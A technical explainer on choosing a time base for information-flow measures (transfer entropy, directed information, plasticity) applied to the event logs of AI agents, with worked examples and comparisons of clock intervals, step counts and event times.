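# Choosing a timescale for information-flow analysis of event-driven AI agents

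## What is measured, and why an agent's log has no natural time step

Information-flow analysis is a family of statistical methods for measuring how much the past of one process helps to predict another. Neuroscientists apply it to recordings of nerve cells, and the same mathematics fits other systems that produce irregular events, such as stock market trades or social media posts. AI agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop, also produce such data. The model reads a message, calls a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it has an answer. The program logs these events. An analyst can use the log to measure how much the agent's behaviour depends on outside input and how much on its own past. The analyst must first choose a time base, the rule for what counts as one unit of time, because the log does not supply one.

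A short invented stretch of log shows the difficulty.

| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:05 | Message arrives | A request to check last night's backup |
| 09:14:09 | Tool call | A query to the backup server |
| 09:14:49 | Tool result | "Finished, two warnings" |
| 09:14:53 | Memory write | A saved note about the warnings |
| 12:14:53 | Message arrives | A question about an invoice |

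The stretch lasts a little over three hours, or about 10,800 seconds. If the time step is one second, only five steps contain an event. If it is one hour, the first four events fall into the same step and their order is lost. If each event counts as one step, the stretch is five steps long, and the three-hour gap counts the same as the four-second gap between the first message and the tool call. Each event also has a mark, which is the information it carries besides its time, such as its type or text. An analysis may use the times, the marks or both.

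### Entropy, mutual information and transfer entropy

Entropy is the average uncertainty about the outcome of a random variable X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and the sum runs over all outcomes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A tool call that is equally likely to succeed or fail has an entropy of one bit. If the call fails only one time in twenty, the entropy drops to about 0.20 nats, because guessing "success" is nearly always right.

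Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about X that comes from knowing another variable, Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The last term is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose an agent repeats a tool call after every failure and at no other time. The result of a call then determines whether the next one is a repeat, so the mutual information between the two is the full 0.20 nats. If the agent repeated calls at random, whatever the result, the mutual information would be zero. Mutual information is symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so it cannot show which variable leads.

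Transfer entropy gets its direction from time. It measures how much the past of a source Y improves the prediction of a target X beyond what the target's own past gives:

T(Y→X) = H(Xₜ | past of X) − H(Xₜ | past of X, past of Y)

*Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains* (Shorten, Spinney and Lizier, 2021) expresses transfer entropy as the mutual information between the source's past and the target's present, conditional on the target's past. In the retry example, suppose each call has a one in twenty chance of failing, independently of everything before it. Earlier repeats don't help predict the next one, but the latest result predicts it exactly, so the transfer entropy from results to repeats is 0.20 nats per call. The transfer entropy from repeats to results is zero, because past repeats don't help predict the next failure.

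Transfer entropy measures prediction and does not by itself establish cause. Shorten and colleagues point out that a significance test on it concerns statistical independence, not causal independence. If a person posts each new job to one agent and, a minute later, to another, the first agent's activity will predict the second's although nothing passes between them. An analyst can remove this effect by adding the person's past messages to both terms of the formula, provided the log contains them.

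Transfer entropy can also miss a real cause. Suppose every twentieth call in the retry example fails. The agent still repeats a call because it failed, and the mutual information is still 0.20 nats. But a history of twenty or more calls is now enough to predict the next repeat, so the results add nothing and the transfer entropy is zero. An analyst who looked back only five calls would get a positive value from the same data. The meaning of a reported value always depends on the history length, which is how much of the past the estimate takes into account.

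The formula contains a present and a past, so the index t must advance by some unit. Shorten and colleagues use equal intervals of time and divide by the interval width, which gives a transfer entropy rate, for example in nats per hour. In the retry example the unit was one tool call, so the result was in nats per call. Converting between the two requires knowing how many calls the agent makes in an hour, which varies considerably in a real log.

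### What an agent's log holds

Coding agents are a well-documented case because they write detailed logs by default. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, in their daily work. The logs cover about 4,300 sessions, with some 357,000 model calls and 433,000 tool calls. The two programs use different formats but record the same kinds of event, each with a timestamp: user messages, the model's reasoning (in encrypted form), text shown to the user, tool calls with their arguments, and tool results. For privacy, the public version of the data leaves out the raw messages and the tool inputs and outputs. It keeps the times, types and text lengths, so researchers can study when events happened and what type they were, but can learn little about their content.

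A tool call has a beginning and an end, and many logging systems store it as a span. *A^2E* (2026), which describes an engine for auditing agents, uses the span model of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, in which each span has a start time, an end time, a status and a link to the parent operation that led to it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) logs separate spans for an agent's activity, model calls, tool calls, memory operations and delegation to other agents, and a typical run has from tens to a few hundred spans. For information-flow analysis, a span is best split into two events, a request and a result. In the log above, dating the whole call by its start would place the backup server's answer 40 seconds too early. The parent links show which operation launched which without any statistics, but they don't show whether the content of a result changed what the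 model did next.

Requests and results also do not always alternate. Zhu and colleagues use the step as their unit, meaning one model call and the tool calls it produces. An average step has 1.2 tool calls, at least one step in ten has two or more, and one in a hundred has four or more. Calls that start together can finish at very different times. When a user writes while the agent is still working, the model receives the message only with the next tool result. The message therefore has a sending time and a delivery time, and the agent cannot react to it in between. Zhu and colleagues count the step that follows as started by a tool, and their step count leaves out any message that never leads to another model call.

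Sub-agents split the record across more logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that helps operators monitor IT infrastructure. Each agent writes its own log, so an analyst following one request has to join the logs of every agent it reached. If the agents passed a shared trace identifier with their messages, the analyst could join the logs directly. Without one, the analyst must match events by time, and the accuracy of the match depends on how closely the agents' clocks agree. Production data can be even less complete. The telemetry from four Microsoft 365 applications in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) has a timestamp for every model call, but additional timing and tool activity for only a subset of the traces.

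*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and found that logging systems cover local activity well, including the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls, timestamps, latencies and the context of the run. Fewer systems record the model's reasoning or the permissions under which an agent acted. Interactions between agents, or between an agent and other software components, are recorded inconsistently. Capturing an interaction requires logging both endpoints and recording which message at one end belongs to which event at the other. Most systems collect data from inside the agent's own software and so miss activity outside it. A smaller group collects data at the boundary. AgentSight, for instance, places probes at the operating system's kernel and at the layer that encrypts network traffic, where it captures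 more of the outside effects and less of the agent's internal context. Only a few systems combine both approaches.

Information-flow analysis cannot include a source that nobody logged. If a colleague makes an unlogged edit to a file and the agent later reads it, the agent's change of course will seem to have no outside cause, and an analyst may credit it to the agent. Wang and colleagues stress that later processing cannot faithfully recover evidence that the logging left out. Some tools they review try to reconstruct an agent's missing reasoning from its visible inputs and outputs. These reconstructions may help a person debug a run, but they should not count as events here, because they are made from the inputs and would therefore show a flow from inputs to "reasoning" by construction.

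### What sets the rhythm

Users cause the longest and least regular gaps between events. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines 24 hours of production data from a coding agent, a search agent and a general assistant, close to 180,000 sessions in all. Sessions spent far more time idle than executing, as people thought, approved actions or came back after a long pause. The number of requests per session also varies widely. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median session contains one request, and one session in a hundred contains 137 or more.

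Once a run is under way, the program sends the next request to the model as soon as it has dealt with the last response, so the wait depends on the tool and no longer on a person. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites traces of tool-using agents in which the median gap between requests is close to zero, against two to five seconds for people in conversation. Tool calls in the data of Zhu and colleagues, however, last anywhere from milliseconds to hours, and the 4 per cent that last over a minute take up 85 per cent of the total tool time. *IdleSpec* (2026), which measured agents on three benchmarks, found that a single run can include waits shorter than one of the model's reasoning steps and waits more than ten times as long.

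Schedulers are the third influence, and many of them follow the clock. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that runs continuously on a user's machine, has a scheduler called the heartbeat that wakes the agent at set intervals to go through a checklist. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with certain Anthropic logins, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, relies on this scheduler. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that agents that join Moltbook are instructed to add it to their heartbeat, after which they fetch a file of directions from its server every half hour and follow them.

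Heartbeats do not always run at the set interval. OpenClaw skips them outside any active hours the user has set, postpones them while other work is running, and skips them if the checklist is empty or none of its tasks is due. A user can also trigger one by hand. The heartbeat prompt reaches the model as a user message, so an analyst who sorts events by sender alone will mistake heartbeats for messages from a person. If the agent replies that nothing needs attention, OpenClaw by default drops the reply, so the session transcript can contain a complete exchange that does not appear in the user's chat.

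OpenClaw also supports cron jobs, the traditional Unix way to start a program at fixed times. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, while a cron job keeps a precise schedule and can run in an isolated session without the conversation history. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* page makes the same distinction for its own agent, whose heartbeat accepts any interval from 60 seconds up. This affects what an analyst can count as the agent's own past, because a model that starts in a fresh session can't access earlier conversation unless the program saved it somewhere. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) used cron jobs to drive thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, but gave each agent one persistent session. Each agent ran about 400 times, or once every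 25 minutes if the runs were evenly spread.

A scheduler can also follow a count. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which several agents search in parallel for better solutions to a problem and submit their attempts to an automatic evaluator. Its heartbeats depend by default on evaluations. An agent is prompted to reflect on its recent work after each of its own evaluations, and to consolidate the shared notes after every tenth evaluation, counted across all agents. Other agents' evaluations can therefore trigger an agent's consolidation prompt. Five evaluations in a row without improvement bring a prompt to change direction. The agents can alter these settings during a run. The time between heartbeats varies with the work. Reflection prompts are regular when measured in the agent's own evaluations, and consolidation prompts when measured in all agents' evaluations,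 but prompts to change direction depend on the scores. The framework still uses a clock to detect new attempts, which the managing program looks for every five seconds.

### Three time bases

The first option is to use clock time, where the analyst cuts the log into intervals of equal width, say one minute, and turns each stream of events into a series with one value per interval. The usual coding, as Shorten and colleagues describe it, is either 1 for an interval that holds an event and 0 for an empty one, or the number of events in the interval. The past of a stream is its values in the last few intervals, and the analyst estimates the probabilities by counting how often each pattern of past values precedes an event. At a width of one minute, the stretch of log at the beginning becomes one interval that holds a message, a tool call, a result and a note, then 179 empty intervals, then one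 that holds the next message.

A step count advances by one at each turn or event, however long it took. Formal descriptions of agents often count time this way. In Li, Yang and colleagues' *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, the agent chooses its action at each step from the history of earlier actions and observations, and the notation for that choice leaves out elapsed time. The data are then a sequence of marks, from which an analyst can compute transfer entropy per step or directed information, a related sum over the whole sequence. The analyst must still define a step. A turn in the Microsoft 365 data is one user request with the complete response, including every model call along the way, while a step for Zhu and colleagues is a single model call with its tools. The average request in Zhu and colleagues' logs takes 8.8 model calls, so counting model calls gives almost nine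 times as many steps as counting requests.

The remaining option is to keep the event times as they are. The past of a stream is then the series of gaps between its latest events and the moment under study. At 09:14:49 in the example, 44 seconds have passed since the last message and 40 since the last tool call. The event rate is the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment. An event-based estimator compares the target's rate given both pasts with its rate given only its own past. Shorten and colleagues avoid estimating the rates directly by comparing the histories that precede the target's events with the histories that precede randomly chosen moments.

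### The example: an agent that answers messages

No published study appears to have used all three time bases to analyze the same agent's logs. Comparing them requires a case simple enough that the true flow of information can be worked out from its rules.

Messages reach an agent at random, six an hour on average. They form a Poisson process, so the chance of a message in the next second is always the same, whatever has happened before, and the gaps between messages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes. The agent answers every message with "ok" after a delay that is also exponentially distributed, with a mean of one minute. The delays are independent of one another and of the messages. The chance that another message arrives before a given message is answered is 6/(6 + 60), or one in eleven. The log records the exact times of the messages, which are the source, and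 the replies, which are the target. Because every reply has the same text, the messages can affect only the timing of the replies.

In the second version, the arrivals and delays stay the same, but each message also carries a yes or a no, with equal probability and independently of the other messages. The reply copies that bit, with a one in ten chance of getting it wrong. The messages now affect both when the agent replies and what the reply contains.

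This example is simpler than a real agent. Its delays are exponential, so the longest 4 per cent of calls would account for about 17 per cent of the total time. In the coding logs of Zhu and colleagues, the longest 4 per cent account for 85 per cent. The example also has no scheduler and no unlogged source.

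## Clock time cut into equal intervals

Cutting clock time into equal intervals is the traditional way to measure information flow between streams of events. According to Shorten and colleagues, earlier applications of transfer entropy to nerve-cell recordings and other event data used this method. It only requires counting the events in each interval, and it works on any log with timestamps.

### The procedure

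The analyst picks an interval width, say one minute, codes each interval as 1 if it contains an event and 0 if not, and chooses a history length for each stream. With one past interval of messages and one of replies, the past can take four patterns. The analyst then measures how often each pattern occurs and how often a reply follows it in the next interval, and uses these proportions as the probabilities in the transfer entropy formula.

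For the agent that answers messages with "ok", the rules of the example fix the proportions that an endless log would show. At a width of one minute they are:

| Previous minute | How often | Chance of a reply in the next minute |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 84.9% | 5.8% |
| Reply only | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| Message only | 5.5% | 66% |
| Message and reply | 4.0% | 15% |

A message that has no reply yet will usually get one soon, while a message that has been answered usually gets no further reply. The replies on their own are as random as the messages, so past replies do not help predict future ones, and the uncertainty about whether the next minute contains a reply is 0.314 nats. Once the analyst knows the previous minute's messages as well as the past replies, the average uncertainty falls to 0.253 nats. The difference, 0.061 nats, is the transfer entropy per interval. Dividing it by the interval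 width, one sixtieth of an hour, gives a transfer entropy rate of 3.7 nats per hour.

Unless transfer entropy is divided by the interval width, results at different widths are in different units. The example agent sends six replies an hour, so only one second in 600 contains a reply, and the transfer entropy per one-second interval is tiny no matter how closely the agent follows its messages. In *Transfer entropy in continuous time*, Spinney, Prokopenko and Lizier (2016) point out that the original formula is already a rate, measured per time step. Where time has no natural step, they define the rate as the transfer entropy over a short period divided by the length of that period, in the limit as the length shrinks to zero.

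The division does not restore information lost by using intervals. The next table shows the same calculation for the same agent at four interval widths, each with one interval of history per stream.

| Width | Transfer entropy per interval (nats) | Rate (nats per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.000045 | 0.16 |
| 1 minute | 0.061 | 3.7 |
| 10 minutes | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| 1 hour | below 0.00001 | practically 0 |

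The agent behaves identically in all four rows, and there is no sampling error because the probabilities come from the rules rather than a finite log. The widest and narrowest intervals both give far too low a value for the information flow, for opposite reasons.

### Replies that share an interval with their message

The formula predicts the present interval from earlier ones. If a message and its reply fall in the same interval, the message does not count as part of the reply's past, and the estimate misses the connection.

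How often this happens depends on the width w and the mean delay d. Messages arrive at random, so the time r between a message and the end of its interval is equally likely to be anything from 0 to w. The reply falls in a later interval if the delay is longer than r. For an exponentially distributed delay, the probability of that is e^(−r/d). Averaging over all values of r gives the share of replies that land in a later interval than their message:

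(1/w) ∫₀ʷ e^(−r/d) dr = (d/w)(1 − e^(−w/d))

With a mean delay of one minute, the share of replies that fall in a later interval than the message they answer is 63 per cent when intervals are one minute wide, 10 per cent at ten minutes and 1.7 per cent at one hour. To raise the share to 95 per cent, the intervals must be about six seconds wide, a tenth of the mean delay.

Agents often react within a single interval. In the coding logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median tool call took 0.3 seconds and nine in ten finished within 13.6 seconds, while the model's median generation time was 5.7 seconds. For a fixed delay shorter than the interval, the share of results that land in a later interval than their calls is the delay divided by the interval width. With one-minute intervals, that is 0.5 per cent for a 0.3-second call and 23 per cent for a 13.6-second call. A whole cycle of call, result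 and next call can fit into one interval, so the estimate misses the effects of the call on the result and of the result on the next call. Spinney and colleagues point out that, in general, a discretisation cannot detect interactions, including feedback, that are faster than its resolution.

If an analyst counted the source's current interval as part of the past, the measure would no longer indicate the direction of information flow, because that interval also contains messages that arrived after the reply.

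### Narrow intervals and long histories

Narrow intervals separate a message from its reply, but covering the same length of history takes more of them. At a width of one minute, five minutes of both streams is ten binary digits, with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns. At six seconds it is 100 digits and about 10³⁰ patterns, and at one second it is 600 digits and about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ patterns. *Information Transfer in Social Media* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2011) gives the rule of thumb that with k intervals of history, the analyst needs on the order of 2ᵏ pieces of data to sample every history.

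Most of these patterns will never occur because the events are sparse, but many sparse patterns remain. With 600 places, 180,301 patterns contain at most two events. The example agent sends about 52,600 replies a year, so most of those patterns would have no reply after them in a year's log.

The estimate is then too high. If a pattern occurs only once in a log, only one outcome follows it, so that outcome looks certain. Adding the source's history splits the data into more such patterns, so the source seems to improve the prediction even when it has no effect. Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, measured this bias on simulated pairs of binary series, using three steps of history and shuffling to remove any relation between the series. The standard estimate was about 35 per cent of its maximum possible value with 100 time steps, and still about 5 per cent with 1,000.

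Ver Steeg and Galstyan subtract an estimate of the average bias, which removed most but not all of the error in their simulations. Kirkley instead adds the amount of information needed to describe the table of counts to the uncertainty that remains. A longer source history needs a larger table, and if it reduces the uncertainty by less than it increases the information needed to describe the table, the measure turns negative, which Kirkley interprets as no flow. Neither correction can recover a dependence if the log is too short to detect it.

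Many analysts have therefore settled for a very short history. *Do News and Social Media Tell the Same Story?* (2026), which estimates transfer entropy in a moving window over sentiment series, found that its windows supported only one past step. In neuroscience, *Early lock-in of structured and specialised information flows during neural development* reports that every earlier interval-based study of cell cultures known to its authors used only one interval of history. Its own recordings were sampled every 40 microseconds, and the history that mattered in one culture went back about 2.8 seconds on average, so keeping full precision with equal intervals would have required a history of around 70,000 intervals.

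With a single interval of history, the interval's width determines both how precise the estimate is and how far back it reaches. At one second, the example agent's replies can be related only to messages from the second before, although the mean delay is a minute, which is why the first row of the table shows 0.16 nats per hour. A compromise width does not remove the conflict between precision and reach. In one simulation by Shorten and colleagues, intervals a fifth as long as the dependence they were meant to capture gave about half the true value, regardless of the amount of data.

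Analysts who know the typical delay can also start the source's history further back, skipping the most recent intervals. Shorten and colleagues describe the usual way to choose how many to skip, which is to try several values and keep the one with the highest transfer entropy. This suits a nerve fibre with a steady conduction time better than a coding agent, whose tool calls vary widely in duration.

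### Idle time

The long pauses in agents' sessions fill the data with empty intervals. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, the median production coding session was executing for only 20 per cent of its lifetime. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, waiting for a person took up 92.3 per cent of all session time. Their average session lasted 8.2 hours and contained about 101 tool calls. It therefore spans roughly 29,500 one-second intervals, of which fewer than one in a hundred can contain a call or a result.

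Empty intervals add rows to the data but little evidence. A log with a million intervals may contain only a few hundred replies, and the estimate's reliability depends mostly on those replies. Shorten and colleagues note that the contribution from the time between target events vanishes on average as the intervals shrink, but an interval-based estimate still has to include that time and its sampling noise.

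Long pauses also make different situations look alike. A five-minute history contains only zeros whether the last event was six minutes or ten hours ago. The estimate therefore treats a user who returns after a coffee the same as one who returns the next morning, although the two may well send different requests and the agent may need to re-read its files in only one case.

The rate per hour also falls. If an eight-hour session stays open for another eight hours with nobody at the keyboard, its rate halves, although the agent responds to its messages exactly as before. This applies to any rate per unit of clock time, whatever the method. One remedy is to cap the length of pauses. When Zhu and colleagues capped each human wait at one hour, the human share of session time dropped from 92.3 to 64.3 per cent. A rate computed on such a log is per hour of shortened time and depends on the chosen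 cap. Removing the nights would also reduce the false flow that appears between unrelated streams when they share working hours.

### Several tool calls in one interval

So far each interval has held a 0 or a 1. This coding treats an interval with one tool call the same as one with four, and it ignores the marks. Recording the number of events keeps the amount of activity, but not the order or type of the calls.

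Keeping the event types greatly increases the number of possible patterns. Zhu and colleagues observed 54 tools in Claude Code and 31 in Codex. An interval can contain any combination of tools, so an interval of Codex activity has 2³¹ possible values, about two billion, even ignoring repeats and order. Grouping the tools reduces this number. Three tools accounted for over 80 per cent of Claude Code's calls and 95 per cent of Codex's, so an analyst might use five symbols: one for each of the three, one for all other tools, and one for an empty interval. Even then, two such streams divided into one-minute intervals have 5¹⁰ possible patterns over five minutes, nearly ten million, compared with 1,024 for the binary coding. In Kirkley's simulations, unrelated series of 10,000 steps with 25 symbols had an apparent transfer entropy of 20 to 25 per cent of the maximum, even with only one step of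 history.

With five symbols, the analyst also needs a rule for intervals that contain several types of call. The rule can keep the first call, the last call or the most frequent type, but each option discards calls that may have mattered. If an agent reads a file and then edits it within one interval, keeping the last call deletes the read that led to the edit.

The second version of the example, in which the reply copies a yes or a no, has the same difficulty with its messages. With one-minute intervals, about 5 per cent of the intervals that have a message contain more than one. The share rises to 42 per cent with ten-minute intervals and over 98 per cent with one-hour intervals. An interval that contains both a yes and a no cannot be recorded as a single bit, and the intervals do not preserve the log's match between each message and its reply. Ver Steeg and Galstyan left content out of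 their analysis for a similar reason. They could have included it in principle, but they would have needed more data or better methods for sparse data.

### How analysts of other event data chose widths

*Followers Are Not Enough* (2014) divided nine weeks of Twitter activity into ten-minute intervals, on the grounds that most people do not write tweets on a scale of seconds. It used histories of one to six intervals, or up to an hour. Nine weeks contain 9,072 intervals, and six intervals of history for each of two users can form 4,096 patterns, so the longest histories had little more than two intervals per pattern on average. The rationale for ten-minute intervals does not apply to agents, because they act within seconds.

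Ver Steeg and Galstyan, also working on Twitter, used intervals of unequal width. They used one second for the present, the finest resolution available from Twitter's interface, and divided the past into stretches of ten minutes, two hours and 24 hours, based on how long people took to retweet. These three stretches, narrow for recent activity and wide for older activity, left only eight possible histories per user. They then compared the transfer entropy between users with the number of links that one user had posted and the other had passed on. The correlation was weak, but they had calculated transfer entropy only from the times of the posts. The same approach could work for an agent with known delays, for instance by dividing the past at ten seconds, one minute and ten minutes, although the order of events within each stretch would still be lost.

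In *The dynamic of information-driven coordination phenomena*, Borge-Holthoefer, Perra and colleagues (2015) studied Twitter activity around five events, including street protests and the discovery of the Higgs boson, and chose the interval width that maximized the total transfer entropy between regions. That width shrank as the events approached, except before Google's purchase of Motorola, an outside announcement, when it stayed constant. Their published formula gives transfer entropy per time step and does not divide by the width, so part of the difference between widths may come from the unit. The finding is still relevant to agents, whose pace also changes, from overnight silence to several tool calls a minute. A width that suits one part of such a log will be wrong for another.

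Neuroscientists have tried interval widths from 40 microseconds to 750 milliseconds on cell cultures, and one study compared ten widths between 1 and 750 milliseconds. *Early lock-in of structured and specialised information flows during neural development* concludes from such comparisons that the results are highly sensitive to the choice of width. Reporting several widths lets readers see how sensitive a result is, but not which width is right.

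### When equal intervals are adequate

Equal intervals lose little if the timestamps are coarse. Shorten and colleagues give the example of calcium imaging, which records nerve cells only about one to ten times a second. At that resolution, a few intervals cover a reasonable history, and the method does about as well as the recording allows. The same applies to an agent's log with timestamps to the nearest minute, because no method can recover the order of events within a minute from the times alone. Shorten and colleagues add that if the process itself moves in discrete steps, the counting estimate converges to the true value as the data grow.

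Some scheduled agents come close to this. If an agent reads its messages only at a half-hourly heartbeat, a message can't affect anything before the next heartbeat. When half-hour intervals end just before each heartbeat, a message always falls in an earlier interval than the agent's reaction to it. The intervals have to follow the heartbeats that ran, since a scheduler may postpone or skip a heartbeat.

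The method also suits questions about hours or days. An operator may want to know whether a busy day for the support desk predicts more tool calls by the agent the next day, and delays of a minute don't matter for that question. Similarly, in an air pollution study, Kirkley tested whether the health-risk category at one Hong Kong station helps to predict the category at another an hour later. Counts or categories suit such questions better than ones and zeros. In the example, 99.8 per cent of hours contain at least one message, so an hourly binary series is almost constant.

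Transfer entropy describes information flow only at the interval length used to compute it. For the example agent, the transfer entropy from one day's messages to the next day's replies is almost zero, because only about one reply in 1,440 falls on a later day than its message. An operator could correctly conclude that the agent carries almost no work over from day to day, but not that it acts independently of its messages, since every reply answers one.

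## Counting steps instead of seconds

Counting steps turns the log into a sequence of marks, such as messages, replies or tool calls. Idle hours no longer dilute the measured flow, because the count does not advance while nothing happens. Histories are also more compact. When the example agent's reply copies a yes or a no, three turns of messages and replies make six binary digits with 64 possible patterns, so a year's 52,600 replies would give an average of about 800 cases per pattern. However, the sequence loses all information about how long anything took.

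### Directed information

Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, is a measure for two sequences that advance together. At each step it asks how much the source's symbols so far reduce the uncertainty about the target's current symbol, once the target's earlier symbols are known, and it adds up the answers. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give the definition for sequences of n steps:

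I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to n

Each term resembles a transfer entropy, except that the history goes back to the start of the sequence instead of covering a fixed number of steps, and the term includes the source's symbol at step i. Including that symbol assumes that Xᵢ comes before Yᵢ. This can fail for clock intervals, but it holds for turns because the message always comes first.

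For the example agent, let step i be one turn, with Xᵢ the content of the message and Yᵢ the content of its reply. In the version that copies a yes or a no, the reply on its own is equally likely to be either, so its uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Once the message is known, only the one in ten chance of an error remains:

H(0.1) = −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.325 nats

Each turn therefore adds ln 2 − H(0.1), about 0.37 nats or 0.53 bits, and a hundred turns add about 37 nats. If the agent always answers "ok", the reply has no uncertainty to remove, so every term is zero. The messages still determine when the agent replies, but counting by turns leaves out that timing.

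Mutual information between the two sequences splits exactly into the two directions:

I(X ; Y) = I(X → Y) + I(Y ↪ X)

The hooked arrow marks the sum that relates each message only to replies from earlier turns. Its terms are I(Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁ ; Xᵢ | X₁…Xᵢ₋₁), starting at the second turn. Abel and colleagues credit this conservation law to a 2005 paper by Massey and Massey. In the example, the messages do not depend on earlier replies, so the hooked-arrow sum is zero and all the mutual information is directed from messages to replies.

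Feedback from replies to messages changes how the mutual information splits between the two directions. Suppose the user's next message repeats the agent's last answer four times in five and reverses it otherwise. From the second turn on, the flow is 0.248 nats per turn from messages to replies and 0.073 from replies to messages, which sum to the mutual information, 0.321. The agent copies messages the same way as before, but the flow into it is a third lower because its last reply now helps predict its next one.

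### Empowerment and plasticity

Massey's definition requires both sequences to start at the beginning and have the same length. An analyst may instead want to know how far the messages of turns 1 to 20 shaped the replies of turns 15 to 40. For such questions, Abel and colleagues define the generalized directed information from steps a to b of the source to steps c to d of the target:

I(Xₐ…X_b → Y_c…Y_d) = Σ I(Xₐ…X_min(b,i) ; Yᵢ | X₁…Xₐ₋₁, Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

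The sum runs from the larger of a and c up to d. The formula now conditions on everything the source emitted before its window, so the influence of an earlier message is not mistaken for that of a later one. When both windows run from 1 to n, the formula reduces to Massey's. The value is zero if the source's window begins after the target's window ends, values for adjacent windows add up, and a conservation law of the same form holds.

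Abel and colleagues use this quantity to define two properties of an agent. Empowerment is the agent's capacity to influence what it later observes, measured as the largest generalized directed information from actions to observations that any agent in a given set can achieve in the environment. Plasticity is its capacity to respond to what it observes, measured as the largest generalized directed information from observations to actions over a set of environments. A log comes from one agent in one environment, so there is nothing to maximize over, and each property is just the generalized directed information in its direction. An agent's plasticity then equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa.

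The two also trade off, because their sum over the same pair of windows cannot exceed a limit set by the windows' length and the number of possible symbols. With two possible messages and two possible replies, a hundred turns can carry at most about 69 nats in both directions combined, and the copying agent's plasticity accounts for 37 of them.

By this definition, an agent has zero plasticity if it always produces the same output, or if its actions depend only on its own earlier actions or on the number of steps so far. Examples are the agent that answers "ok" and a scheduled agent that works through a fixed rota without reading anything.

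If each observation follows with certainty from the actions before it, every agent in that environment has zero plasticity. An agent tested on a simulated file system may read a file and act on every line of it, but the same sequence of actions always returns the same text, so the observation adds no information once the actions are known. Logs from a deterministic test bench and a live deployment can therefore give different plasticity values for the same agent. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of observations on the agent's internal state or memory instead, and leave the details to later work.

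All of these results assume that agent and environment take turns in discrete time, with each action and observation drawn from a finite set. Deployed agents do not keep to this pattern. A model call can launch several tools at once, and a user can send three messages before the agent answers any. The analyst has to make the log alternate, for instance by merging the three messages into one observation or inserting empty actions between them. The analyst must also decide whether an hour of silence from the agent counts as an action. Counting one empty action per minute would make the number of steps depend on clock time again.

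Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, take a step towards making plasticity easier to compute in Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. They replace the sum over whole histories with a reward for each step, I(Sₜ₊₁ ; Aₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ), which measures how much the new state influences the next action given the previous state and action. They then find the behaviour with the highest total reward using a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a situation as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. In a test environment with two states and two actions, this behaviour had about 0.92 of a possible 1 bit of plasticity per step and no empowerment. In a gridworld with a noisy room and a predictable one, the agent went to the noisy room.

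This method finds the most plastic behaviour when the environment's rules are known, but it does not estimate an agent's plasticity from its log. The step reward also covers only what is new at each step. If an instruction arrives at step 1 and takes effect at step 5, directed information can count it, but the step reward at step 5 does not. Lucas and Precup acknowledge the discrepancy. In their runs, behaviours that were equally good by the equation differed in total plasticity.

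### Three step counts for one log

The analyst must also choose what counts as a step. The following excerpt comes from the copying version of the example, in which the second and third messages arrive close together and the agent gets the last reply wrong.

| What advances the count | Resulting series |
|---|---|
| Each turn | yes → yes; no → no; yes → no |
| Each reply, with the messages since the last one | yes → yes; no, yes → no; nothing new → no |
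| Every event, in merged order | message, reply, message, message, reply, reply |

Counting in turns gives the clean value of 0.37 nats per reply, but only if the log records which message each reply answers. Delays vary, so a later message can get its reply first. If the analyst pairs messages with replies in the order they occur, about 91 per cent of the pairs are correct, and the rest match a reply with an unrelated message. Estimating from these pairs gives about 0.29 nats instead of 0.37, although the agent's rule is the same.

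When steps are counted by the agent's own events, each step has one reply but a variable number of messages, so the source's symbol is no longer a single yes or no. In the example, 83 per cent of replies follow exactly one new message, about 9 per cent follow none, and about 8 per cent follow two or more. A reply that follows no new message still answers an earlier one, so the analyst needs a history that goes back further than the latest step.

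In the merged order, the types of earlier events help predict the type of the next one. When a message arrives and nothing else is pending, its reply is the next event with probability 60/(60 + 6), or 10/11. If nothing is pending, the next event must be a message. Half of all events are messages, so the type of the next event has an uncertainty of 0.693 nats if the earlier events are unknown. Knowing their order reduces this by 0.53 nats, even when every reply is "ok".

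Transfer entropy is nevertheless zero for this series if the analyst codes messages and replies as separate binary sequences. With only two types of event, every position without a reply holds a message, so the messages' past adds no information beyond the replies' own past. A third type, such as tool calls, would break this overlap and could change the result, even if the agent handled its messages just as before.

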